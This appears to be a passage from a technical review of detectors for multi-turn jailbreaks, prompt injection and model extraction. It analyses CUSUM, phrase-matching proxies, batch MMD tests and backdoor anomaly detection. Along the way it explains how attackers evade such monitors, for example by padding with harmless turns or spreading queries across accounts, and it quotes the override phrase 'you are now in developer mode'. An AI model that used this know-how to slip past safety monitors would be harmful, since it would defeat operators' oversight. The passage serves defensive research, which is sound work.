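| Turn | Steady rise: deviation | Steady rise: G | Ups and downs: deviation | Ups and downs: G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0 |
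| 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.2 (alarm) | −0.9 | 0 |

The steady conversation triggers an alarm at turn 4. The other never does, even if the same four deviations repeat forever, because G never gets above 0.9. But the other conversation contains the most suspicious single turn, so any single-turn threshold that flagged the steady conversation would also flag the other.

Resetting G to zero stops an attacker from using harmless turns to push the total far below zero before an attack. Without the reset, 20 turns of small talk at −0.3 each would take the total to −6, and an attack would have to make up that 6 before it could raise an alarm. But harmless turns still reduce a positive total, so the conversation with ups and downs could come from an attacker who follows every risky message with a bland one.

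### Delay and false alarms

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm level or by subtracting a small extra amount, called slack, from each turn's score. Either change also delays the detection of real attacks.

Suppose that the deviations in ordinary conversations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and that an attack raises the mean to 0.5. Standard approximations give these averages:

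| Slack | Alarm level | Turns until a false alarm | Turns until the attack is detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 27 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 340 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2,600 | 12 |

With no slack, G rises and falls at random in ordinary conversations and eventually reaches the alarm level. A slack of 0.25 makes such false alarms much less likely, but detection then takes eight turns. The successful attacks in *PsychoPass* averaged 3.3 turns, so even the fastest of these settings would usually be too slow.

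A better formula wouldn't remove this problem. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, uses a standard result for the average number of observations that the best possible sequential test needs:

ln(1 ÷ α) ÷ D

Here α is the probability of a false alarm, and D is the average amount by which one observation from an attack raises the logarithm of the odds of an attack. With α at 1%, the evidence has to multiply those odds by about 100. Doing that in 3.3 turns means multiplying them by about four each turn, which takes fairly strong signs. Weak signs need more turns, so adding them up works only against slow attacks.

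### What the optimality theorem assumes

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal in a particular sense. Among tests with the same average time between false alarms, it has the shortest worst-case delay. But Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, point out that such results assume independent observations and a particular kind of score, the log-likelihood ratio:

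log(probability of the observation in an attack ÷ its probability in ordinary use)

The theorem also assumes that the observations switch at one moment from one fixed distribution to another. Conversations don't meet these assumptions, because each message depends on the earlier ones and escalation is gradual by design. Computing the probability of a message in an attack also requires some knowledge of attacks. An operator with only benign data can therefore still run CUSUM, but without the theorem's support.

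Benign data are enough to set both the baseline, which is the average score of ordinary turns, and the alarm level. To set the alarm level, the operator runs the test on harmless conversations that were not used to fit the score, records the highest G in each, and picks a level that 99% of the conversations never reach. About 1% of similar conversations will then raise a false alarm. *TERM* (2026) sets an alert threshold in a similar way for a monitor that runs while the model writes its reply. It uses the highest score in each benign sequence and aims for a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

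Benign data can't show whether the score rises during an attack. If it doesn't rise, as in *Breaking the Assumptions*, CUSUM has no increase to add up.

### Counting suspicious phrases

Corll's detector is for proxies, programs that sit between an application and a language model and check each request without calling another model. It searches every user message for handwritten patterns in several categories. A phrase such as "you are now in developer mode" counts as role confusion and has a weight of 0.5, while a claim that an administrator has approved the request has a weight of 0.3. A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches. The score for the conversation, capped at 1, is

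peak + 0.45 × m + 0.15 × (c − 1) + bonuses

The peak is the highest turn score, m is the share of turns with any match, and c is the number of different categories matched. One bonus adds 0.2 when the scores rise over at least three turns in a row, and another adds 0.7 when the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The proxy blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7.

For example, a conversation might have four turns that score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, with the two matches in different categories. The peak is 0.5, half the turns match and there are two categories, so the total is 0.5 + 0.225 + 0.15 = 0.875, and the proxy blocks the request. A weighted average in which the last turn counts twice as much as the first would give only 0.23.

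Despite its name, the formula doesn't keep accumulating evidence, because m is the share of messages that match, not their number. Under the published formula, if every turn scores 0.5 in one category, the basic total is 0.95 whether the conversation has one turn or forty. An attacker can lower m by adding harmless turns. With role-confusion phrases alone and no bonuses, the total stays below 0.7 as long as fewer than 44% of the messages match.

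Corll tested the formula on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 benign ones. It detected 90.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.20% of the benign conversations. Nearly all the benign conversations were real people's chats with ChatGPT, which makes the low false-positive rate more convincing than one measured on synthetic data.

The detection rate is less convincing. Corll assembled 579 of the attacks from sentences in single adversarial prompts, choosing sentences that fell into the detector's own categories, so most of the attacks were bound to contain suspicious phrases. The rate also drops to 77.4% when the 0.45 in the formula is lowered to 0.375. Corll describes choosing 0.45 on one set of conversations and measuring the final rates on another, but the published results for both sets have 588 attacks and 10,066 benign conversations, so they may be the same conversations.

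The formula detected nothing in SafeMTData, a collection of Crescendo-style attacks, or in social-engineering conversations from hh-rlhf. Corll considers both outside the scope of a phrase-matching tool and leaves them out of the 90.8%. Crescendo messages contain no telltale phrases, so every turn scores 0 and no formula for combining the scores can detect the attack.

### Adding up a learned risk score

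*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied CUSUM to a score learned by a neural network. It detected 89.7% of the attacks in SafeMTData, with a false-positive rate of 8.0%.

At each turn, the detector reads the hidden state of the target model, Qwen 2.5 7B, after the user's message and before the reply. It measures that state along five directions associated with refusal and combines the measurements with 64 learned features. A small network uses these to produce a risk r between 0 and 1, which the detector converts to log-odds, log(r ÷ (1 − r)). The baseline is the average log-odds in benign conversations. If that average corresponds to a risk of 0.2, a turn with a risk of 0.5 is about 1.39 above the baseline and adds that amount to G.

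When G is high but still below the alarm level, a second network simulates sixteen three-turn continuations of the conversation, eight with messages drawn from known attacks and eight with harmless messages. If G ends up much higher in the attack continuations, the detector raises the alarm early.

These are the results on three collections of attacks. The warning is the number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful reply.

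| Collection | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

On average, the five guard models in the comparison, which judge each turn separately, raised the alarm after the harmful reply. But the amount of warning depends heavily on what counts as harmful. Yan and colleagues used three automated classifiers and counted a reply as harmful if at least two flagged it. When one flag was enough, SafeDream's alarm on XGuard-Train came an average of 1.53 turns too late.

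Removing CUSUM raised detection on XGuard-Train from 88.7% to 93.8% and the average advance warning from 1.11 to 1.49 turns, but it also raised false positives from 7.9% to 13.8%. This is the usual trade-off between delay and false alarms. A stricter threshold on the risk score alone would also have reduced false positives, so the comparison doesn't show how much of CUSUM's lower false-positive rate comes from adding up the scores.

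The risk score required many labels. The label for each reply in the training conversations was the share of the three classifiers that classified it as harmful. XGuard-Train alone has about 30,000 attack conversations. The CUSUM baseline is the only part derived solely from benign conversations.

GPT-4o wrote those benign conversations, matching each attack in topic and approximate length. The matching controls well for subject matter and removes the simplest length confound, but it doesn't show how often the detector would flag real users. The attacks in XGuard-Train average about five turns, so the matched benign conversations are also short. The baseline also includes no slack, and a harmless 20-turn conversation would give G many more chances to reach the alarm level.

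Some evidence suggests that the order of the turns matters. In a test of the network that tracks the conversation, shuffling the turns reduced the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633, and a network that processed each turn separately reached only 0.517. However, when Yan and colleagues removed the tracking network from the full detector, which they describe as reducing it to single-turn classification, it still detected 83.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 9.8%. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with 0.517.

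### Adding up within one prompt

Alshaalan and Rodrigues apply CUSUM to the tokens of a single prompt. They aim to detect optimised suffixes, such as those produced by GCG and its more fluent successors, which perplexity filters often miss.

Their score is the entropy of the model's prediction at each position:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The sum runs over every token that could come next. H is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible, and 3.0 if 20 are. Unlike perplexity, entropy measures how uncertain the model was before it reached the next token. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that a suffix often raises this uncertainty for many tokens in a row, even when the prompt's overall perplexity is normal.

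The baseline comes from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before each user message. The detector takes the median entropy over that text, subtracts it from the entropy at each of the user's tokens, and divides by a measure of the usual spread. This step requires no examples of attacks or benign user prompts.

Setting the alarm level did require attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts for each of six models. They split the prompts into five parts, chose the level with the best F1 score on four, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used for testing.

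They also picked benign prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks, so the whole-prompt perplexity filter performed at chance. CUSUM reached an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. Its F1 score was higher than the best windowed perplexity filter's on every model, though by only 0.001 on Vicuna 7B.

On Llama 2 7B, the F1 score was 0.82, and about 80% of the prompts that raised an alarm were attacks. These figures imply a detection rate of roughly 84% and a false-positive rate of about 22%. That false-positive rate is far too high for blocking prompts, but the detector could be useful for choosing which prompts to send to a slower check. In a separate test on 17,297 mostly harmless prompts, the detector reduced calls to the first version of Llama Guard by 42% without lowering the combined F1 score.

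The clearest evidence for adding up weak signs comes from a comparison on Llama 2 7B between CUSUM and a threshold on single tokens. CUSUM raised the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.82 using each token's entropy, and from 0.73 to 0.87 using each token's improbability, the basis of perplexity. Improbability was therefore the better signal, but most of the gain came from accumulation.

This setting suits CUSUM because a suffix starts abruptly and can run for dozens of tokens, whereas a Crescendo attack builds gradually over a handful of turns. Prompt length could also have helped, since the main version has no slack and G tends to climb higher by chance in longer prompts. Adding a suffix makes a request longer, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe matching the prompts on perplexity but not on length.

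### Pooling evidence across users

An attacker can also spread attempts over many conversations or accounts, leaving too little evidence in any one. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), addresses this with a test that compares the hidden states of a whole batch of prompts to those of an attack-free reference set.

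A two-sample test starts by assuming that both samples come from the same population. It measures the difference between them and checks how often attack-free batches differ that much by chance. If only one in 1,000 attack-free batches differs that much, the operator has good reason to think that something in the traffic has changed.

A standard measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

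MMD² = average similarity within the batch + average similarity within the reference set − 2 × average similarity between them

Suppose that two prompts have a similarity of 1 if they are on the same topic and 0 otherwise. The reference set is half cooking and half tax, so its average similarity is 0.5. For a batch with the same mixture, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If 10% of the batch is about picking locks and the rest is split evenly between cooking and tax, MMD² is 0.415 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.015. With 5% about locks, it is 0.00375. Halving the share of lock-picking prompts divides MMD² by four, so mixing an attack with harmless traffic makes it much harder to detect.

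An adaptive test looks for the places where the two sets differ most, instead of using one fixed measure of similarity. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) describes a general test of this kind. It places a few bell-shaped bumps in the space of points, then moves and resizes them to fit the regions where the new data are unusually dense or sparse compared with the reference set. Such a flexible search will always find some difference, even between two harmless batches. Grosso and colleagues therefore repeat the search on many anomaly-free batches and compare the new result with the results from those batches.

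The ICML test is also adaptive, needs only attack-free data as its reference, and returns the features that distinguish the suspicious prompts. On the llama3-jailbreaks collection, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also found two almost unrelated groups of jailbreaks, elaborate scaffolding and direct requests. The paper's abstract gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

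Rates are available for the simpler MMD test on a different threat. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tried to detect people who copy a model by sending it thousands of questions and training another model on the answers. They used batches of 1,500 queries and set the threshold by comparing benign batches with each other. Here are the results for MMD and for a version of Mahalanobis distance, with the detection rates at three levels of dilution:

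| Test | False-positive rate | 5% attack queries | 10% attack queries | 25% attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% |

Batches have to be large. On a subset of the data with 10% attack queries, MMD detected 93.6% of batches of 1,500 but only 4.8% of batches of 100. The reference set also has to be free of attacks. When 5% of its queries were attacks, the false-positive rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%, and the test detected almost none of the batches that also contained 5% attacks.

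A lone escalation attack would be nearly undetectable with such a test. Five Crescendo messages make up 0.33% of a batch of 1,500, so the resulting MMD² would be about 225 times smaller than for an equally distinctive attack that made up 5% of the batch. Pooling can help only when many attackers, or one very persistent attacker, send similar prompts.

Detection is harder still on real traffic. Khilar ran the MMD test on weekly logs of people's conversations with ChatGPT, using thresholds from earlier weeks that were meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 11.6%. Ordinary users also act in groups, for example when hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and their interests change from week to week.

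### From a batch to an attacker

A batch alarm is evidence about the batch as a whole. If 10% of a batch of 1,500 prompts are attacks, the alarm is correct, but 1,350 of the prompts are harmless, so an operator who blocked everyone in the batch would mostly block innocent people.

The features from an adaptive test narrow the search to a region, but they don't identify a person. Suppose a region normally contains 20 prompts per batch and now contains 50. About 30 of them are probably new in kind, but the count can't show which ones. The two groups of jailbreaks in the ICML paper also appear in benign data, so ordinary users write prompts with the same features.

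Khilar's own test, which looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift together, can detect an attack and still miss most of the accounts involved. In successful detections on the weeks used to develop it, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were attackers, but these were only 12% to 31% of all the attacking accounts. It also raised an alarm in about 80% of the weeks in which a few harmless accounts ran a standard set of maths questions, because their queries looked just like an attempt to copy the model.

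Other evidence, such as payment records or network addresses, can fill some of the gap. In one experiment, Khilar assumed that an operator had already identified 30% of the attacking accounts and searched for others that moved with them. The search recovered 96% to 100% of the attackers, but it relied on knowing how many there were.

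## What "without labelled attack data" means, and whether the argument holds

Khilar's search for attacking accounts used no labelled prompts, but it did use the number of attackers. Many detectors that supposedly work without attack data depend on some such piece of information. It can enter at four stages:

- fitting the detector, if developers train it on attacks or store harmful prompts for comparison
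- choosing features, layers and settings, if they try several and keep the ones that separate attacks best
- setting the threshold, if they pick the level that gives the best results on labelled examples
- measuring performance, when they count how many attacks the finished detector catches

The measurement stage always needs attacks, because a detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags. With benign data alone, an operator can measure only a false-positive rate. The other three stages can in principle be done without attacks, but when a method is said to need none, this is often true only of the fitting. For example, Zhang and colleagues list Manifold Trajectory Kinetics among the detectors that need "zero jailbreak training data". This description is accurate because they fitted it without jailbreaks, but its reference set contains 800 harmful requests, and they compared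 its settings on real jailbreaks.

### An encoder trained on injections

Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection sounds as if it needs no attacks at all, since "zero-shot" normally means handling a task without training examples. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, say that it needs no prior knowledge of attack types. The method compares the embedding f(x) of an e-mail with the embedding f(x′) of a clean version of the same e-mail:

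drift = 1 − (f(x) · f(x′)) ÷ (‖f(x)‖ × ‖f(x′)‖)

The drift is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A large drift suggests that the e-mail contains an injection.

The data came from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to hijack an AI e-mail assistant. GPT-3.5 wrote a clean version of each injected e-mail. Sekar and colleagues kept about 86,000 of these pairs and generated the same number of pairs in which both e-mails were clean. They fine-tuned the encoder on roughly 12,000 pairs, labelling two clean e-mails "similar" and a clean e-mail and an injected one "not similar". The encoder therefore learned from labelled attacks to move injected e-mails away from clean ones. As Sekar and colleagues acknowledge, the method is zero-shot only after this step.

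Unlabelled attacks also affect the threshold. The detector fits two bell curves to the drift scores, treats the lower one as clean, and sets an initial threshold where the curves cross. It then adjusts the threshold to keep the estimated false-positive rate below 3% and to flag about 50% of all pairs. Half the test pairs contained attacks, so the 50% target matched the actual share. In an inbox where one e-mail in 1,000 is an attack, there would be too few attacks to form a second curve, and the 50% target would be far too high.

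| Encoder | Detection rate | False-positive rate, published | False-positive rate, implied by precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 81.8% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.8% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.5% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 94.5% | 2.2% | 3.7% |

The last two columns should agree, but they don't. The overall detection rate for Sentence-BERT is also odd. The study gives a rate of at least 86.2% for each of the five attack categories, so the overall rate should be at least 86.2% too, but it is lower. The published results may come from more than one run. The error rates are fairly low whichever figures are used.

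A bigger problem is that the test supplied a clean version of every e-mail, which a real inbox doesn't. The operator would need a program to write the clean version, and a program that could reliably remove injections would already solve most of the problem. GPT-3.5 didn't always remove them completely. In one published example, it deleted a false statement about the assistant's authority but kept the instruction to send a confirmation message.

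### Known attacks as a guide to unknown ones

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) openly uses attacks. Yang, Fu and colleagues worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer assistant is built on a language model, and wanted a filter that would detect new kinds of jailbreak. Existing filters can do this badly. In a preliminary test, Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12% of the same prompts encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

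Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to separate 6,905 safe prompts from 12,233 unsafe ones. They also used 17,176 known jailbreaks, in a second training objective that pushed the model's confidence scores for jailbreaks away from its scores for ordinary prompts. The detector then measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new prompt to the mean of the safe prompts and to the mean of the unsafe ones, and keeps the smaller distance:

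d(x) = min(d_safe(x), d_unsafe(x))

An anomaly is a prompt far from both means, so a prompt's score is its distance to the nearer one. A prompt at distances of 9 and 4 scores 4. A plainly worded harmful request should lie near the unsafe mean, so it isn't an anomaly, and blocking it is left to the classifier.

The test used 1,050 jailbreaks, made with ten methods, and 954 ordinary prompts. The detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. This implies about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. But 640 of the ordinary prompts were unsafe requests in plain language, so the false-positive rate on the 314 harmless ones could be anywhere from zero to about 10.5%, depending on how many of the false alarms they caused.

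Yang and colleagues tried thresholds at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the training scores and highlighted the 99th, which did best on the test attacks. Several of the ten attack methods also produce text that looks nothing like the training prompts, such as Base64, ciphers and translations into Zulu. A harmless question in Zulu might look just as unusual, so a fair test would include some.

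After each alarm, the filter updates itself on the flagged prompt. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. But Yang and colleagues updated it only with flagged prompts that were jailbreaks. In a live service, false alarms would go into the updates too, and the filter could learn to block harmless prompts like them. Preventing that would require someone to label the flagged prompts.

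### Where attacks enter

The table shows which stages of each detector's development used harmful examples. A classifier trained on attacks also learns from them which features to rely on, so a "yes" for fitting implies a "yes" for features.

| Detector | Fitting | Features and settings | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivicShield | no | unclear | no |
| Neighbourhood detector | no | unclear | probably not |
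| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | harmful requests, no jailbreaks | yes | no |
| CUSUM on entropy | no | unclear | yes |
| Peak + Accumulation | handwritten attack phrases | yes | unclear |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis distance | yes | yes | no |
| Latent Adversarial Detection | yes | yes | fixed in advance |
| *PsychoPass* | yes (attacks only) | yes | unclear |
| Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection | yes | yes | unlabelled attacks |
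| AdaptiveGuard | yes | yes | yes |

Only CivicShield and the neighbourhood detector may have avoided harmful examples at all three stages. Of these, only CivicShield examines whole conversations, and its results may come from counting turns. There is therefore very little direct evidence that a benign-only detector can catch escalation, and the case for one depends mostly on an argument with four premises:

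1. Benign conversations fill a region, or follow a family of paths, that a detector can learn from examples.
2. An escalation attack has to travel from a harmless start to a request that the model would refuse outright, and benign conversations rarely do so.
3. The chosen representation shows this movement.
4. The false-positive rate depends on benign data alone, so an operator can set the threshold without attacks.

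If all four were true, a detector fitted to benign conversations would flag escalation attacks at a false-positive rate of the operator's choosing.

### Learning what is ordinary

The usual definition of an ordinary region is the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the benign data, such as 95%. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls this a density level set. It contains every point x where p(x), the density of benign data, is above a cut-off chosen so that the region holds 95% of the data. The detector only has to estimate the region's boundary, which generally takes fewer examples than estimating the whole density. This is encouraging for an operator with limited data.

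The strongest objection to the first premise is that benign use is too varied. People write to a general assistant in many languages, about subjects as different as homework, grief, legal disputes and unfinished novels. The paths their conversations take vary even more, because any subject can follow any other. Kulkarni's detector, which was trained only on synthetic conversations, flagged 99.1% of the harmless real ones, so the region it had learned as ordinary was nearly useless.

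The first premise is plausible for a narrow service such as a customer-service assistant, but much less so for a general chatbot. A toll-road company's customers, for example, mostly ask about invoices, payments and accounts, and the company can fit a detector to its own records and refit it as traffic changes. But if recent traffic contains unnoticed attacks, refitting would include them in what the detector treats as ordinary.

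### Whether an attack has to travel

The second premise follows fairly naturally from the definition of escalation, but an attack doesn't have to end in a request that the model would refuse. The last message in a Crescendo attack can be as bland as "write that as a paragraph". Das and Fioretto describe mosaic attacks, in which each prompt looks innocent on its own and the attacker assembles the forbidden result from the answers.

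A defender can argue that the conversation as a whole still reaches forbidden material, even if the user's messages do not. This is reasonable, but the detector must then measure the model's replies, or hidden states that reflect the whole history. If it waits for the final reply, the model will already have written the harmful text.

The claim that benign conversations rarely move this way is more doubtful. A chemistry student might move from fertiliser to warehouse explosions, and a crime writer might move from a character's childhood to the murder. The evidence on how often this happens is poor. *PsychoPass* contains no benign conversations, and Kulkarni's threshold on path length flagged at least 29% of harmless conversations, which suggests that long paths are common among them.

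An unusual conversation isn't necessarily harmful, and in *TrajGuard*, Liu and colleagues concede something similar about the geometry of hidden states. When the geometry triggers an alarm, their system pauses the reply and has a second language model judge whether the prompt and the unfinished text are harmful. If it judges them safe, generation continues and the system resets its accumulated risk score, so the same harmless oddity doesn't keep raising alarms.

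This is a good reply, because a detector with many false alarms can still be useful if each one causes a short delay instead of a refusal. However, the second model's judgement depends on its safety training, so the complete system now depends on examples of harm. The conversation that fooled the first model may also fool the second.

Harmful prompts can also sit close together among ordinary ones. The prompts in MaliciousInstruct were usually nearer the benign centre than harmless prompts were. Tight clustering wouldn't matter if the cluster lay outside the benign region. The second premise could still hold if each point on an escalating path is ordinary but the order of the points is unusual. The detector could then flag the escalation only if its features can represent that order.

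### Whether the representation shows it

Developers often choose features after seeing which ones separate attacks from benign inputs. A detector fitted only to benign data may therefore still owe its success to attack data. The best remedy is to choose features using some attacks and test the detector on others. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics does fairly well by this standard, since Zhang and colleagues compared several of its settings on three attacks and the detector then did well across ten. But the next attack may not resemble those ten, and none of them was an escalation attack.

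Mechanistic anomaly detection is a harder test of the same idea. It aims to flag outputs that a model reached by an unusual internal process, without specifying that process in advance. Normal behaviour is defined only by trusted examples, in which the model is known to work as intended.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested this on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The researchers fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the names that trigger correct answers, then tested them on hard questions with names absent from the fitting data. A good detector therefore had to ignore both changes and flag only the switch to the faulty rule.

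These are AUROCs for detectors fitted only to trusted examples. "Best" is the detector that did best on that task. A dash means that Llama had not learned to switch rules on the test questions, so there was nothing to detect.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
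| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Language inference | 0.736 | 0.957 | – | – |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | – | – |

Detection was very good in arithmetic. On the other tasks, results were mixed for Mistral and mostly close to chance for Llama, and no detector worked across all the models and tasks. Changes in the data may partly explain some of the failures. In the science questions, nearly every correct answer was "true" in the trusted examples and "false" in the test, which is an extreme change. Population had a similar problem, although detectors on Mistral worked despite it. The poor detection on sentiment is harder to explain, because both models had clearly learned to switch rules.

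The gap between "average" and "best" shows how much a few labelled anomalies can help. For language inference on Mistral, picking the right detector raised the AUROC from 0.736 to 0.957, but an operator without labelled anomalies couldn't have known which one to pick. Adding more detectors of the same kind wouldn't have helped much either. The results of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor were correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers, so the two mostly succeeded and failed together.

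A more successful method, which doesn't measure distances between hidden states, appeared the following year. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's parameters and record how each change affects the model's error on every input. For a test input, the error is how far the changed model's output departs from the original model's output, so the method needs no correct answer.

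If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanism, their errors should rise and fall together. Suppose a trusted input has errors of 1, 3, 2 and 4 under four changes. Under the same changes, a test input with errors of 2, 6, 4 and 8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input, while one with errors of 3, 4, 1 and 2 has a correlation of 0. The detector averages a test input's correlations with all the trusted inputs and treats a low average as an anomaly.

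Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. In one model, the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.554, the best of the other detectors based on hidden states reached 0.761, and functional attribution reached 0.982. When the researchers trained a model to make its hidden states look normal, the three AUROCs were, in the same order, 0.660, 0.910 and 1.000.

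These results show that a detector can work very well without examples of the anomaly if it has the right representation, but they don't resolve the failures of 2025. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried only the addition task from the quirky models, with trusted and test questions of equal difficulty, and scored 1.000, which earlier detectors had already scored on addition with the harder split. They also chose each detector's threshold for image models to maximise its score on labelled data.

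The link to escalation is even weaker. A backdoor added by fine-tuning can form a separate mechanism in the model's parameters, but a Crescendo attack uses the model's ordinary abilities to continue a conversation and follow instructions, so there may be no separate mechanism to find. Speed is another obstacle. The method took about 12 seconds per input on a model with two billion parameters and 26 seconds on one with eight billion, using a high-end processor. Methods based on hidden states took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model.

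### What a benign threshold guarantees

The fourth premise has the firmest support. A threshold at the 95th percentile of benign scores should flag about 5% of similar conversations, and conformal p-values make this exact. The operator sets aside n benign conversations that played no part in fitting the detector, and records one score for each. A new conversation then gets

p = (1 + number of stored scores at least as high as the new one) ÷ (n + 1)

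The detector flags the conversation if p is no greater than the target false-positive rate, α. With 199 stored scores and a target of 5%, it flags a conversation if no more than nine stored scores equal or exceed its own, because (1 + 9) ÷ 200 = 0.05. Even if the scoring method is bad, a new benign conversation's score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10 in 200 chance of being in the top ten and being flagged.

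The calculation assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 200 scores is equally likely. Independent conversations from an unchanging population meet this condition. It fails if the operator counts several turns from one conversation as separate examples, or if the stored conversations are from last year and users now behave differently.

Scores from the fitting data can also break the assumption, because a detector usually fits those examples better than new ones. In AdaptiveGuard, for example, a threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores should have flagged about 1% of ordinary prompts, but it flagged about 3.5% of those in the test.

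Even with exchangeable data, 5% is an average over all the sets of conversations the operator might have stored. For any one set of 199, the true rate will usually be between 2% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds of four earlier detectors with 200 benign prompts and a target of 5%, then measured rates from 3% to 9%. With n stored conversations, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a stricter target of 0.1% requires at least 999 conversations.

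A guaranteed false-positive rate doesn't show how many attacks a detector will catch. A program that flagged 5% of conversations at random would meet the same guarantee and catch 5% of attacks. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out that there are infinitely many ways to choose a region holding 95% of the benign data. If benign scores follow a standard bell curve, a detector could have a 5% false-positive rate by flagging everything more than 1.96 from the centre, everything below −1.645, or everything within about 0.063 of the centre. The first two regions overlap only below −1.96, and the third overlaps with neither.

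### The hidden assumption about attacks

Choosing well among those regions requires some idea of where attacks fall. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, says which choice is best. Among all detectors with the same false-positive rate, the highest detection rate goes to the one that flags the largest values of the likelihood ratio:

density of attacks at x ÷ density of benign inputs at x

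A benign-only detector can estimate the denominator of this fraction, the density of benign inputs, but has no information about the numerator, the density of attacks. Flagging the points where benign inputs are rarest amounts to assuming that attacks are spread evenly over the whole space, which is the case where this ranking is best.

The next table has four regions of equal size, with invented shares of benign conversations and of two kinds of attack.

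| Region | Benign | Concentrated attacks | Evenly spread attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday help | 90% | 10% | 25% |
| Chemistry coursework | 5% | 80% | 25% |
| Verse in Old English | 3% | 0% | 25% |
| Scrambled text | 2% | 10% | 25% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, a benign-only detector flags the two rarest regions, verse and scrambled text. It catches 50% of the evenly spread attacks, and no other choice of regions does better. But it catches only 10% of the concentrated ones. A likelihood-ratio test would flag chemistry coursework instead, at the same false-positive rate, and catch 80%. The benign-only detector's model of benign users is accurate, but it misses most of these attacks because they imitate chemistry coursework, which is not one of the rarest regions.

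Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, proved that this assumption is part of the method. They define the density h(x) of benign data relative to a reference distribution μ, and call a point anomalous if h(x) is at or below a cut-off ρ. They then consider an ordinary classification problem in which one class is the benign data and the other consists of samples from μ, with ρ samples from μ for every benign one. The probability that a point x is benign is

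h(x) ÷ (h(x) + ρ)

This is above one half exactly when h(x) is above ρ, so the two problems have the same solution. Finding anomalies is the same as separating benign data from μ, with μ in place of the attacks.

Steinwart and colleagues note that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly assume that μ is uniform. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) makes the same point about one-class support vector machines. The assumption is sometimes reasonable, and *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) shows that when it holds, flagging the smallest p-values is the most powerful test available. But it describes Crescendo poorly, because the attacker deliberately stays close to ordinary conversation.

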